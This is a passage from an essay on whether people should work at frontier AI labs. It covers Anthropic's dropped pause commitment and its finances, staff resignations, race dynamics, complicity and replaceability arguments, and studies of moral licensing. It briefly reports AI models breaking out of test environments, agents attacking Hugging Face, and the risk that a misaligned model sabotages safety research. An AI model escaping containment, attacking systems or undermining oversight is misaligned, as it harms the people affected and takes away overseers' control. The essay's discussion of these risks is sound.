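Money may also explain why Anthropic removed its binding commitment. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the company was worth about $4 billion when it had the commitment and $380 billion when it removed it. The blog is right not to claim that one caused the other, because models also became much more capable and competition became fiercer over the same period.

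Anthropic's conduct that same month is evidence against the simplest version of the money theory. It refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could drive customers away however it ends. So the company will give up money for some principles. But refusing a customer is quite different from halting development, because a lab can turn down one contract and keep competing.

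### What the labs paused in 2026

Both labs did pause some work in the summer of 2026, after their models broke out of test environments and got into real computer systems. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, goes further, reporting that both took steps to pause training while they investigated.

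These pauses were real but limited. OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model. Anthropic said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", but it was reportedly working on stronger models too. Suspending a test that has gone wrong is sensible and requires little sacrifice from a lab, but it doesn't show whether the lab would suspend its next big model for months while a rival continued, as the fifth premise requires.

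### What the race costs and what investors expect

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026), which describes the company's November 2 filing. Quarterly revenue growth slowed to about 47%, from about 144% in the second quarter. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, most of which was an accounting charge.

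Anthropic has committed to roughly $895 billion in future spending, mainly on computing and infrastructure, and this is the number that matters most for safety. It equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, and Anthropic's cash on hand would cover about 15% of it. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing quickly or keeps raising money, and both depend on its models staying competitive. During a long pause in training, it would still earn income from its existing models, but customers would start to leave once rivals offered better ones, and Anthropic would still have to pay for computing.

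In its October prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Nolan, the company also warned that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. No insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophe. The State of AI argues that these warnings carry more weight in a prospectus than in an essay, because a company is liable for what it tells prospective shareholders. But liability can also make the warnings less meaningful, since it encourages lawyers to list every risk they can think of.

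The prospectus is less clear about what Anthropic would give up. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reports that Anthropic will not slow development unilaterally, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) says the filing leaves the company "wiggle room" on its founding commitment. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. It may sacrifice some profit for safety, but the law does not require it to do so whenever the two conflict.

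A small example from September shows the commercial pressure. When both labs released new models, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, while Anthropic advertised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Perhaps Anthropic had got better at distinguishing legitimate questions from dangerous ones, which would have helped customers without harming anyone. To judge this, an outsider would need to know how many dangerous requests got through as well as how many interventions there were.

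### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said both were racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". He also said people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior staff put this more mildly in public than in private.

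Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible, as Nolan reports. Coxon had worked under this lesser-evil argument and no longer accepted it.

According to The Next Web, he thought the safety work was inadequate to the pressure around it and that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such technology. He did not call the work fake, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. But he worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said that paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes felt excessive and helped people justify pressing on. This is a useful criticism of the first premise,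 because a lab that exaggerates how reckless or how close its rivals are will too easily conclude that it must continue.

Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from talking up the company's technology. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as sharply. He said he was leaving the industry.

More than 100 million people saw the posts within days. Lichtenberg notes that senior researchers had said much the same before to far smaller audiences, and attributes the larger audience partly to growing public anger about data centres. What Coxon's colleagues said is evidence, at least about what people inside the labs believe, but the size of the audience is no evidence that he was right.

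Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). A year earlier, he had written in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current models were pretty well aligned, and his worry is about future models.

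Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior an AI lab's employees are, the more worried they tend to be. He wrote that the labs continue because of commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible developers would otherwise win. As far as there is a plan, he wrote, it is to make AI systems that can align their successors better than people can align today's systems. He said many staff "desperately want to slow down", and he had signed a letter that July asking for ways to do so. He stays because he hopes his work will make extinction less likely.

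A third colleague, Joe Benton, had already left Anthropic's safety team in late August and was about to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped between being replaced by less conscientious people if they stop and possibly taking part in enormous harm if they continue.

Hubinger's figure is a personal guess about an unprecedented event. Many serious researchers put the chance far lower. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical answer was 5% for extinction or something similarly severe. Whatever the exact chance, Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Benton all think the danger is serious and that competition makes it worse, but they disagree about where a worried person can do the most about it.

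Hubinger's reply is harder to reconcile with the labs' argument than Coxon's resignation is. *Core views* said that Anthropic should act as though alignment might be impossible until it had good evidence otherwise. Anthropic's head of alignment science now says there is no plan. Anthropic and its staff have warned of the danger, as they said they would, but the company has not stopped building AI.

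### The best replies for the labs

The labs' strongest reply is that AI development would continue without any one of them. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its customers would move to OpenAI, Google and the Chinese labs, and its safety researchers would lose their access to some of the world's best models. If those rivals are less careful than Anthropic, the danger could easily rise.

The labs can also point to their influence. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published similar safety frameworks within nine months. CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, but counts in its favour that it has probably improved some competitors' practices and that commercial success brings influence over policy. Politicians are more likely to listen to the maker of a leading model than to a small institute. Hubinger's words also carried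 weight because of where he works.

This influence can spread bad practices as well as good ones. If other labs copied the promise to pause, they may also copy its removal. A lab may also use its influence on policy to protect itself. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic's draft AI bill, which leaked in the autumn of 2026, was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. He also notes that a lab can be the best available and still not be good enough, which both sides tend to miss.

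Executives at both companies have also replied that safety and capability don't really conflict, because more powerful models usually follow their users' intentions better. Even if that is true, the rare failures of a more powerful model can do much more damage.

### Why every competitor can use the same argument

Altman wanted OpenAI to be an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders wanted to be more careful than OpenAI. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded xAI in 2023, saying he wanted to build safer AI than his rivals. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence the next year. Each founder could say that the race was happening anyway and needed someone more responsible in it, but each new company also became another competitor that the others cite as a reason not to slow down.

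A simple model shows how this can happen even if everyone is sincere. Suppose each of two labs believes it is the more careful one. The table gives invented figures for the chance of catastrophe as either lab sees it.

| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| This lab races | 20% | 12% |
| This lab slows down | 22% | 5% |

If its rival is racing, each lab prefers to race too, because it thinks the risk is 20% if both race and 22% if it leaves the field to a careless rival. So both race and the risk is 20%, although both would prefer the 5% risk they could have if they slowed down together. They can't both be right about being the more careful lab, but neither has to be lying. Each lab's decision to race also confirms the other's assumption that its rival would race.

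In this version, a lab that cares only about safety would slow down if it could be sure its rival would too, since a 5% risk is better than 12%. A trustworthy agreement would be enough. Now suppose that winning the market is worth as much to each lab as a 10-point reduction in risk. If its rival slows down, a lab's net loss is 12 − 10 = 2 points if it races and 5 if it slows down too, so it will be tempted to cheat. A penalty worth more than 3 points would remove that temptation as long as the rival keeps the agreement. If the rival races, a lab's net loss is 20 − 10 = 10 points if it races too and 22 if it slows down, so the penalty would have to exceed 12 points to make it slow down.

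The lesser-evil argument is therefore strongest when there is no agreement to stop. It may excuse a lab for not stopping alone, but not for opposing a rule that would make every lab stop.

### Proposals for shared limits

Late in 2026, both labs moved towards such a rule. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

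OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested setting a limit using perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave the right word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid labs from going below a certain value.

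Four days later Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at carrying out tasks without making it much better at predicting text. A lab could then stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. These are serious objections, though a company that wanted no limit at all could raise them too. His offer and the published figures are some evidence that Anthropic does want a limit.

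An agreement between two American labs would leave out Google, Meta and the Chinese companies. Benton points out that it could also expose the labs to antitrust claims, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. A government could permit the agreement or impose the limit itself. The American government, at least, has the power to act against a single lab. The Next Web reports that in June 2026 the White House invoked national security authority to force two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide.

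Benton also wants outside checks, because an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He would require companies to report incidents and near misses, and to let independent assessors verify that they meet minimum standards. Without checks like these, each lab would have to take its rivals' word that they had slowed down, and it would seem safer to assume the first column of the table.

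How long a lab can pause without losing its lead depends on how many competitors pause too. If CA23 is right, Anthropic alone could pause for less than a month before a rival caught up. If all the leading American labs paused together, their nearest rivals would be Chinese labs, which the comparison between Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests are around six months behind, at least in hacking. A longer pause would also need China's agreement. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that in June 2026, the same week as Anthropic's paperwork for its share sale, the company's own institute said the world should keep open the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. If Anthropic cannot pause alone, its case for continuing to race depends on how hard it works to make a pause possible for everyone.

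## What an individual employee is responsible for

An employee decides whether to take a job, how to do it and when to leave, but one engineer cannot pause Anthropic or redesign Instagram. Philosophers mostly judge the employee's decisions by how far the person takes part in a wrong, or by what would change if the person stayed away. The same job can look bad by one standard and harmless by the other.

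### Taking part in someone else's wrong

Complicity is responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits and to which you contribute. A clerk who sells burglars the plans of a bank vault is complicit in the burglary without stealing anything. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor, and Robert Goodin, a philosopher, argue that complicity comes in degrees. It is worse if the wrong is worse, and it also depends on the contributor:

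- Centrality: how close does the contribution come to being essential?
- Voluntariness: could the person have refused at a reasonable cost?
- Knowledge: did they know, or should they have known, that they were contributing to a wrong?
- Shared purpose: did they want the wrong to happen?

Voluntariness and knowledge act roughly as multipliers on blame, so someone who had no choice, or no way of knowing about the wrong, bears little blame even for a large contribution to it. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose adds blame even if the contribution is small.

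An engineer who tunes Instagram's recommendations contributes more directly to compulsive use than one who maintains Meta's payroll system. Someone who joined Instagram in 2012 could hardly have foreseen the verdicts of 2026, but anyone who joins now can read about them and needs a reason for thinking the juries were wrong. Most engineers at Meta could find other work, though those on US H-1B visas, which require a sponsoring employer, generally have at most 60 days after leaving to find a new sponsor.

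Lepora and Goodin also think complicity is sometimes the right choice. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, aid agencies fed refugees in camps controlled by the leaders of the genocide, who took some of the aid. The agencies had a reason to leave, but leaving meant abandoning hungry people.

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues instead that people are accountable for what a group does if they knowingly join in and mean to do their part, however little difference they make. One of his main examples is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945. More than a thousand planes took part, so the city would have burned even if any one of them had been absent. If each airman counted only the difference his own plane made, all of them could conclude that they had done nothing wrong, and nobody would be accountable for destroying the city.

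Kutz's view seems right about Dresden, but it is harder to apply to a large company, because people can describe the common project in several ways. Someone who maintains React at Meta might say the project they joined is building React, while a critic might say it is making Meta profitable, a description that also covers the person who cleans the offices. The view is most convincing for people whose own task is to make the harmful product work.

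### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams described the best-known case of this kind in 1973. George is a chemist with a young family, and his poor health limits the work he can take. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague says that if George refuses, the job will go to a man without such scruples, who will pursue the research more zealously.

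If only results matter, George should obviously accept the job, since his family will have an income and the weapons will be developed more slowly. Williams thought George had a strong reason to refuse, and objected that judging only by results treats him as a mere link between other people's plans and the outcome. Williams held that George has a special responsibility for what he does himself. His opposition to such weapons is part of who he is, so he can't be expected to drop it whenever someone else is ready to do worse.

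MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, accepts for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but doubts that many people are in George's position. Many graduates have no deep commitment against working in oil or finance. Others have such a commitment, but it rests on a mistake. For example, a climate campaigner may hate the idea of working for an oil company because such companies make climate change worse. MacAskill argues that if taking the job would reduce emissions, integrity requires the campaigner to reconsider. He also thinks that Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did so to pay for Karl Marx's research, showed more integrity by staying than he would have by leaving.

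This is a good answer to someone who refuses a job out of mere distaste, but it works less well against someone who is committed to never making weapons himself. If that is George's commitment, he has made no mistake about the facts, because he never claimed that his refusal would slow the research.

### The replaceability argument

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same job if a given person did not. MacAskill, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, first applies the idea to good work. If Sophie would save ten lives a week at a charity and the next applicant would save nine, she saves only one additional life a week by taking the job.

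He then applies it to harm. Suppose Sophie could become an engineer at a petrochemical company and give away much of her salary:

1. If Sophie refuses the job, someone else will take it.
2. That person will do at least as much harm as she would.
3. So nobody is worse off because Sophie took the job.
4. Some people are better off, because she gives money away or does the work more carefully.
5. Therefore the harm is no reason for her to refuse.

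MacAskill asks which job does more good, not what anyone has a duty to do. He also excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as contract killing.

The third step works for carbon dioxide because the gas affects everyone, so nobody is worse off if total emissions don't rise. But if a different trader speculated on wheat, they would make different deals and hurt different people. MacAskill still allows such a job if the harm is an unintended side effect, but unless the trader does less harm than a replacement would, the good must be much greater than the harm. Working on Instagram seems closer to trading wheat than to emitting carbon dioxide, since two engineers would probably make different changes and affect different teenagers.

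His most striking example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save about 1,200 Jews. Schindler shows that working inside a terrible enterprise can be admirable. But he deliberately ran his factories badly, while most employees at technology companies do their jobs as well as they can.

Suppose a person would do harm *h* in a job. If they turned it down, the company would have a chance *p* of finding a replacement, who would do harm *r*. Taking the job therefore adds *h* − *pr* units of harm. The table assumes that an ordinary worker would do 100 units.

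| Person considering the job | Chance of a replacement | Harm if they take it | Expected harm if they refuse | Harm added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary worker | 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 15% more careful | 90% | 85 | 90 | −5 |
| 15% more careful | 70% | 85 | 70 | +15 |
| 10% more productive, no more careful | 90% | 110 | 90 | +20 |

If the careful worker takes the job, they do good only if the company has more than an 85% chance of filling it anyway. The last row shows why talent can make things worse. Companies try to hire the best applicant, so the person with the offer will probably do more than the runner-up would, which means more harm if the work is harmful.

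### Where the argument fails

Todd (2015), in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, wrote that when someone turns down a skilled job, it often stays empty because no suitable substitute is available. Benjamin Todd is another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, which had popularised the argument that workers are replaceable, so this was a retreat from its earlier position. 80,000 Hours added that a person who suits a job well is probably not very replaceable in it.

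Economics offers a rough way to estimate the chance of replacement across an industry. If one more person becomes willing to do a kind of work, total employment in it rises by about *d*/(*d* + *s*) jobs, where *d* and *s* measure how strongly employers' hiring and the supply of workers, respectively, respond to pay. If *d* is 1 and *s* is 0.5, the industry gains two thirds of a job, so the effective chance of replacement is one third. The careful worker in the table would then add about 52 units of harm by joining. *s* is smaller for scarcer skills, which weakens the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway.

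Todd (2012) pointed out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that a replacement leaves a job that someone else must fill, which sets off a chain. If an engineer refuses a post at Meta and a hospital's best programmer takes it, the hospital may be worse off. Nobody can trace the whole chain, so the excuse that someone else would take the job is uncertain even for someone who cares only about results.

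A safety researcher who dismisses the harmful side of the job because someone else would do it must also discount the good side.

The moral objection would remain even if someone else were certain to take the job. Suppose a gang has a second killer waiting in case the first refuses. The victim will die either way, so the first killer adds no harm, but is still a murderer. Being replaceable may affect how much difference a person makes, but it doesn't make them innocent. MacAskill accepts this for contract killing. The dispute is about how far this reasoning extends to lawful jobs, where the harm is usually unintended and many people share in causing it.

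### Four jobs

The engineer who maintains React at Meta has the job that is easiest to defend. Instagram uses React, but so do companies that harm nobody, and Instagram could run on another toolkit. The engineer contributes little to compulsive use and need not want any of it. If they left, neither Instagram nor React would change much, so they can't claim to be doing enormous good either. Moving React to a foundation also makes it easier to say that the project they have joined is React rather than Meta.

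A biologist at Google DeepMind whose salary comes from advertising contributes very little to any harm YouTube does, because YouTube uses hardly any of the results of their research. The biologist does benefit from that harm, and may improve Google's reputation. If the biologist left, YouTube would carry on as before, and science would lose whatever they could do better than a replacement.

Alignment researchers at an AI lab contribute much more directly, since their methods can go into the models the lab sells. They also know more about the danger than almost anyone. In their favour, they are trying to prevent the harm. Much depends on which project they work on. In the earlier invented example, a project that helped the product a little cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.06 percentage points overall, while a project that started a race raised it by 0.14. If a team leader's replacement would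 have 80% of the leader's effect, both good and bad, then staying lowers the risk by 0.012 points on the first project and raises it by 0.028 points on the second.

A safety tester's job can be the hardest to judge. If a company can't release a model without the tester's approval, that approval is central to any harm the model does, although the tester's purpose is to prevent it. Suppose a careful tester would block seven of ten dangerous models, and the likely replacement would block four. By staying, the careful tester stops three more dangerous releases than the replacement would. But if managers would overrule a refusal, the tester stops none, and the tester's approval makes the other three models look safer than they are.

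Someone considering a job testing products for safety should ask whether a tester has ever delayed a release, and what happened next. A tester deserves little blame for missing a danger despite honest work, but a great deal for seeing it and approving the release under pressure, even if the next person would have approved it too.

### The advice for and against joining an AI lab

The best-known advice on these jobs, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), answers "it's complicated". It recommends considering jobs in technical safety, some kinds of governance research and advocacy, policies for releasing models safely, and security against theft of model weights. It argues that these jobs can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. Researchers at a lab also have stronger models, more computing power and better access to the people who would have to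 use their findings.

According to the same advice, most jobs at these companies mainly speed up AI, and readers should avoid jobs in capabilities research, marketing, fundraising and sales unless they trust the company a great deal. People who do join should keep friends and savings outside the company, watch for changes in their role and be ready to quit. 80,000 Hours does not think harmful work is excused because someone else would do it, since labs hire quickly and pay well, which suggests that talent is scarce. It also sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself even if someone else would do it.

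The organisation discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president. He has since joined Anthropic. These ties don't make the advice wrong, and much of it would discourage applicants.

Remmelt (2024) argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that even safety researchers should stay away from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The post gives four reasons. Safety methods cannot keep up as engineers make models more complex and connect them to more of the world. The research helps the labs build products, and findings about dangerous capabilities may inspire people to create more of them. Competition pushes labs to move staff to commercial work. Finally, a visible safety team helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

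Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the original version of the 80,000 Hours advice, replied that the organisation disagreed. He said working at a lab could be the best step for some readers, even in a role outside safety. Remmelt had complained that people could apply for jobs without seeing the organisation's advice about the risks. Hilton's colleague Conor Barnes reported that they had removed one Anthropic job from their job board and restored missing links to that advice.

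Derek Shiller, another participant, doubted that the labs' safety work was merely ceremonial. He argued that capabilities researchers would take the danger more seriously if they had lunch every day with someone who worried about it, and that only employees can blow the whistle. Remmelt agreed that whistleblowing was the key issue, but had seen too little of it. There has been more since. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026), for example, reports that Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and said its safety team faced constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". His statement supports Shiller's claim that insiders can warn the public, but also Remmelt's claim about commercial pressure.

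A LessWrong commenter on *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argued that if safety-minded people refuse jobs at AI labs, less skilled and less worried people will take them, and the lab's culture will get worse. Remmelt answered that this treats a collective choice as an individual one. If a whole community stopped recommending the labs, the public would see that experts did not endorse them. A lab would also find it much harder to replace a thousand researchers than one. Employees have begun to act together, but while staying in their jobs. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,300 people at frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for ways to slow automated AI development.

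In 2025, Joe Rogero published a broader case against joining a frontier lab. When software engineers ask whether they should work at one, Rogero always says no, because most of the labs' safety work either helps them build stronger models or gives them an excuse to. Rogero praises some of their research but doubts that one more researcher would change the outcome. Labs will probably keep their most sensitive information from junior staff, and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance. Anyone good enough to be hired can probably do good research elsewhere, so Rogero recommends policy work or independent research groups.

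Rogero is probably right that a new employee has little influence over a lab's strategy, but a researcher doesn't need to control the strategy to do useful work. METR and Redwood Research found serious gaps in OpenAI's monitoring from outside the company, but OpenAI's own staff had to fix them. An applicant should therefore compare a particular job inside a lab with a particular job outside it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith publicly weighed the good and harm Anthropic does when he joined the company in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he writes that AI has at least a one in ten chance of destroying humanity's future and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He still thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, and that he could do unusually useful work there. He published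 his criticisms partly so that people wouldn't take his job as a full endorsement. One commenter thought the essay read as a complete case for not joining.

### What has changed since 2023

80,000 Hours has become more cautious in its advice about working at leading AI labs. Its 2023 summary said that many roles at these labs had high potential to reduce risk, while the later version says that some do. The organisation last revised the advice substantially in August 2024, after Sam Altman's dismissal and return and the departure of several OpenAI safety researchers. The page still gave that date in September 2026, so the advice does not reflect Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause.

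Todd updated his view in a May 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, though his short answer was still that "it's complicated". He said it would be frightening if nobody at the top labs worried about safety, but that most people who disagree with a company's mission leave within a couple of years. He warned that it is suspiciously convenient to conclude that the most useful job is at a famous company that pays very well. He advised applicants to have a concrete plan and suggested writing down in advance what would make them reconsider, because standards slip gradually.

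A newer page, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, tells people already at these companies that they have rare influence, which may soon disappear. This is advice about using such a job well and doesn't show that more people should take one.

### Disagreements about facts and about ethics

Much of this dispute would disappear if people agreed on the facts. Todd thinks the main factual disagreement is over the chance of catastrophe. People who think alignment research is almost hopeless tend to see a long pause as the only way out, so they have little reason to help a lab. People who think humanity will probably survive tend to look for ways to improve the odds. Karnofsky told Robert Wiblin in an interview that things have about a 50% chance of going well even if developers stay reckless. Rogero dislikes anyone's odds. Karnofsky and Rogero could share every moral principle and still give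 an applicant opposite advice.

| Question | Mostly about | Evidence or argument that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Would the lab find someone equally good? | Facts | How long similar jobs stay open, and who else applied |
| Does the research reduce risk by more than it speeds up AI? | Facts | Where earlier methods ended up, and how soon others would have found them |
| Can employees change what a lab does? | Facts | Cases in which staff objected, and the results |
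| May I take part in a wrong that would happen without me? | Ethics | Dresden, George and the second killer |
| Should I judge my choice alone, or as one of many people making it? | Ethics | What follows if everyone reasons the same way |

Carlsmith expects someone who joins a harmful institution to strengthen it by default, though the person's own work may have the opposite effect. Even if joining has good results, he says, it could still be impermissible. His intuition is that joining is right for at least some of the people he knows at AI companies. George would need more than an intuition, because he already accepts that taking the job would have better results.

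People also disagree about whether outsiders should judge these choices. In *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Eevee (2023) asked effective altruists, who try to do good as efficiently as possible, not to criticise people for doing safety work at the labs unless those people asked for feedback. Eevee argued that strangers rarely know someone's reasons and that nobody yet knows which approach to safety will work. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that most people affect the world most through their careers, so their careers should affect their standing. He also warned that labs can attract idealists by calling an ordinary product job "safety". Another commenter, Larks, pointed out that people don't wait to be asked before telling a friend not to drive drunk.

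Habryka and Larks are right that a job can be open to criticism, but drunk driving is an easy case because everyone agrees that it is dangerous. A critic of a safety researcher should first find out what the researcher works on, what they could do elsewhere and what would make them leave.

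## How good work changes the incentives of companies and staff

Believing that good work justifies a business may change how people behave. An Instagram manager who is proud of PyTorch might worry less about a feature that keeps teenagers awake, or might feel that a company capable of making PyTorch should treat teenagers better. Psychologists have found some evidence for both reactions. Economists have studied the related question of how a good reputation changes what a company and its staff stand to lose.

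### Moral licensing

Moral licensing means behaving worse after doing something good, because the good act seems to have earned it. In the best-known demonstration, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found in 2001 that people who had chosen a Black applicant for one job were then more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) lists many later examples, including one in which people cheated more after merely imagining that they had given to charity.

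In 2015 Irene Blanken and colleagues combined 91 such studies, with 7,397 participants, and estimated the effect at 0.31 standard deviations. The average person who had first done something good then behaved worse than about 62% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Blanken and colleagues also noticed that published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones. Journals prefer striking results, so the average published effect is usually too high. Kuper and Bott tried to correct for this in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (2019), using two methods. The first builds on the fact that a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. If small studies report larger effects than big ones, researchers can extend the trend to estimate the effect in a very large study. This gave −0.05, or no licensing.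 The second method estimates how often studies without a significant result go unpublished and adjusts for the missing ones. This gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the first figure might be too low and the second too high. Both are imprecise, and *Licensing via Credentials* gives 95% confidence intervals of −0.26 to 0.16 for the first and 0.06 to 0.29 for the second.

Donnelly and colleagues tested licensing more directly by rerunning the experiments. They drew studies at random from the literature, published their plans in advance and recruited two and a half times as many people as the original studies. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but in only 8% of the 25 new ones. Of the new findings, 72% showed no significant effect and 20% showed the opposite of licensing, moral consistency, in which people who have done something good go on to behave better. The original studies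 had been too small. Even if the effects they reported had been real, a typical study would have had only a 59% chance of detecting the effect it reported.

One explanation is that licensing depends on having an audience. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments and sorted them by whether anyone could see what the participants did. After correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 when people knew others were watching and about zero when nobody was. The data were about nine times as likely if licensing happens under observation as if it doesn't, and about nine times as likely if it doesn't happen in private as if it does. Donnelly and colleagues ran all their experiments online, where participants are usually alone, so they may have removed the condition that produces the effect.

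| Estimate | Effect size | Share of the comparison group that the average "licensed" person behaves worse than |
|---|---|---|
| Blanken and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.31 | 62% |
| Kuper and Bott, allowing for missing studies | 0.18 | 57% |
| Kuper and Bott, extending the trend from small to large studies | −0.05 | 48% |
| Rotella and colleagues, observed, corrected | 0.51 | 69% |
| Rotella and colleagues, unobserved, corrected | −0.01 | 50% |

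This is a promising explanation, but the experiments differed in many ways besides observation, and Rotella and colleagues could not classify 35 studies. They suggest that a good reputation lets people behave slightly worse without others thinking badly of them, but they don't expect anyone to donate to charity and then steal a car.

If they are right, licensing is more likely in companies than in the average online experiment, because companies publicise their good works. But an executive's decision to approve a harmful feature differs greatly from a choice made by a student who has just imagined giving to charity, because it takes months, involves many people and puts far more money at stake. Moral licensing may influence people at technology companies, but it deserves much less weight than its popularity suggests.

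### When the employer gives to charity

Most engineers at Meta have never worked on React or PyTorch, so if they feel licensed to behave worse, it is because of their colleagues' good work. Rotella and colleagues left out studies of this second-hand licensing, but John List and Fatemeh Momeni tested something close to it in a real workplace in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021).

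List and Momeni hired more than 1,500 people online for a short job copying out text from scanned images. Workers could cheat by reporting that a readable image was illegible, or by taking an advance on their pay and not finishing the work. Cheating was at least a fifth more common among workers who learned that the employer would also give money to a children's charity. The effect was stronger when List and Momeni presented the donation as made on the workers' behalf, which suggests that workers took some of the credit for it.

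A major strength of the experiment is that the workers thought they were doing an ordinary job. Its result is in some tension with the finding that licensing disappears when nobody is watching, because these workers were at home. They did know, however, that an employer would see what they sent in. The job was also brief and anonymous, and the victim was the employer that had made the gift. Engineers who have spent years at a company may react differently. List and Momeni also did not test whether a company's charity makes its staff more willing to harm customers.

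### Companies that do good after doing harm

Matthew Kotchen and Jon Jungbien Moon looked for a similar pattern in whole companies. In *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility* (2012), they used 15 years of separate ratings for good and bad conduct at nearly 3,000 listed companies. Companies that did more harm went on to do more good. The pattern was stronger in industries that attract more public scrutiny, which suggests that companies were partly responding to criticism.

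Companies that had harmed the environment, human rights or relations with local communities tended to do good in the same area. But companies with problems in corporate governance, meaning how a company is run and who holds its managers to account, mostly did good in other areas instead of reforming their governance. Critics of Meta would recognise that pattern, since handing React to a foundation does not change who controls Meta.

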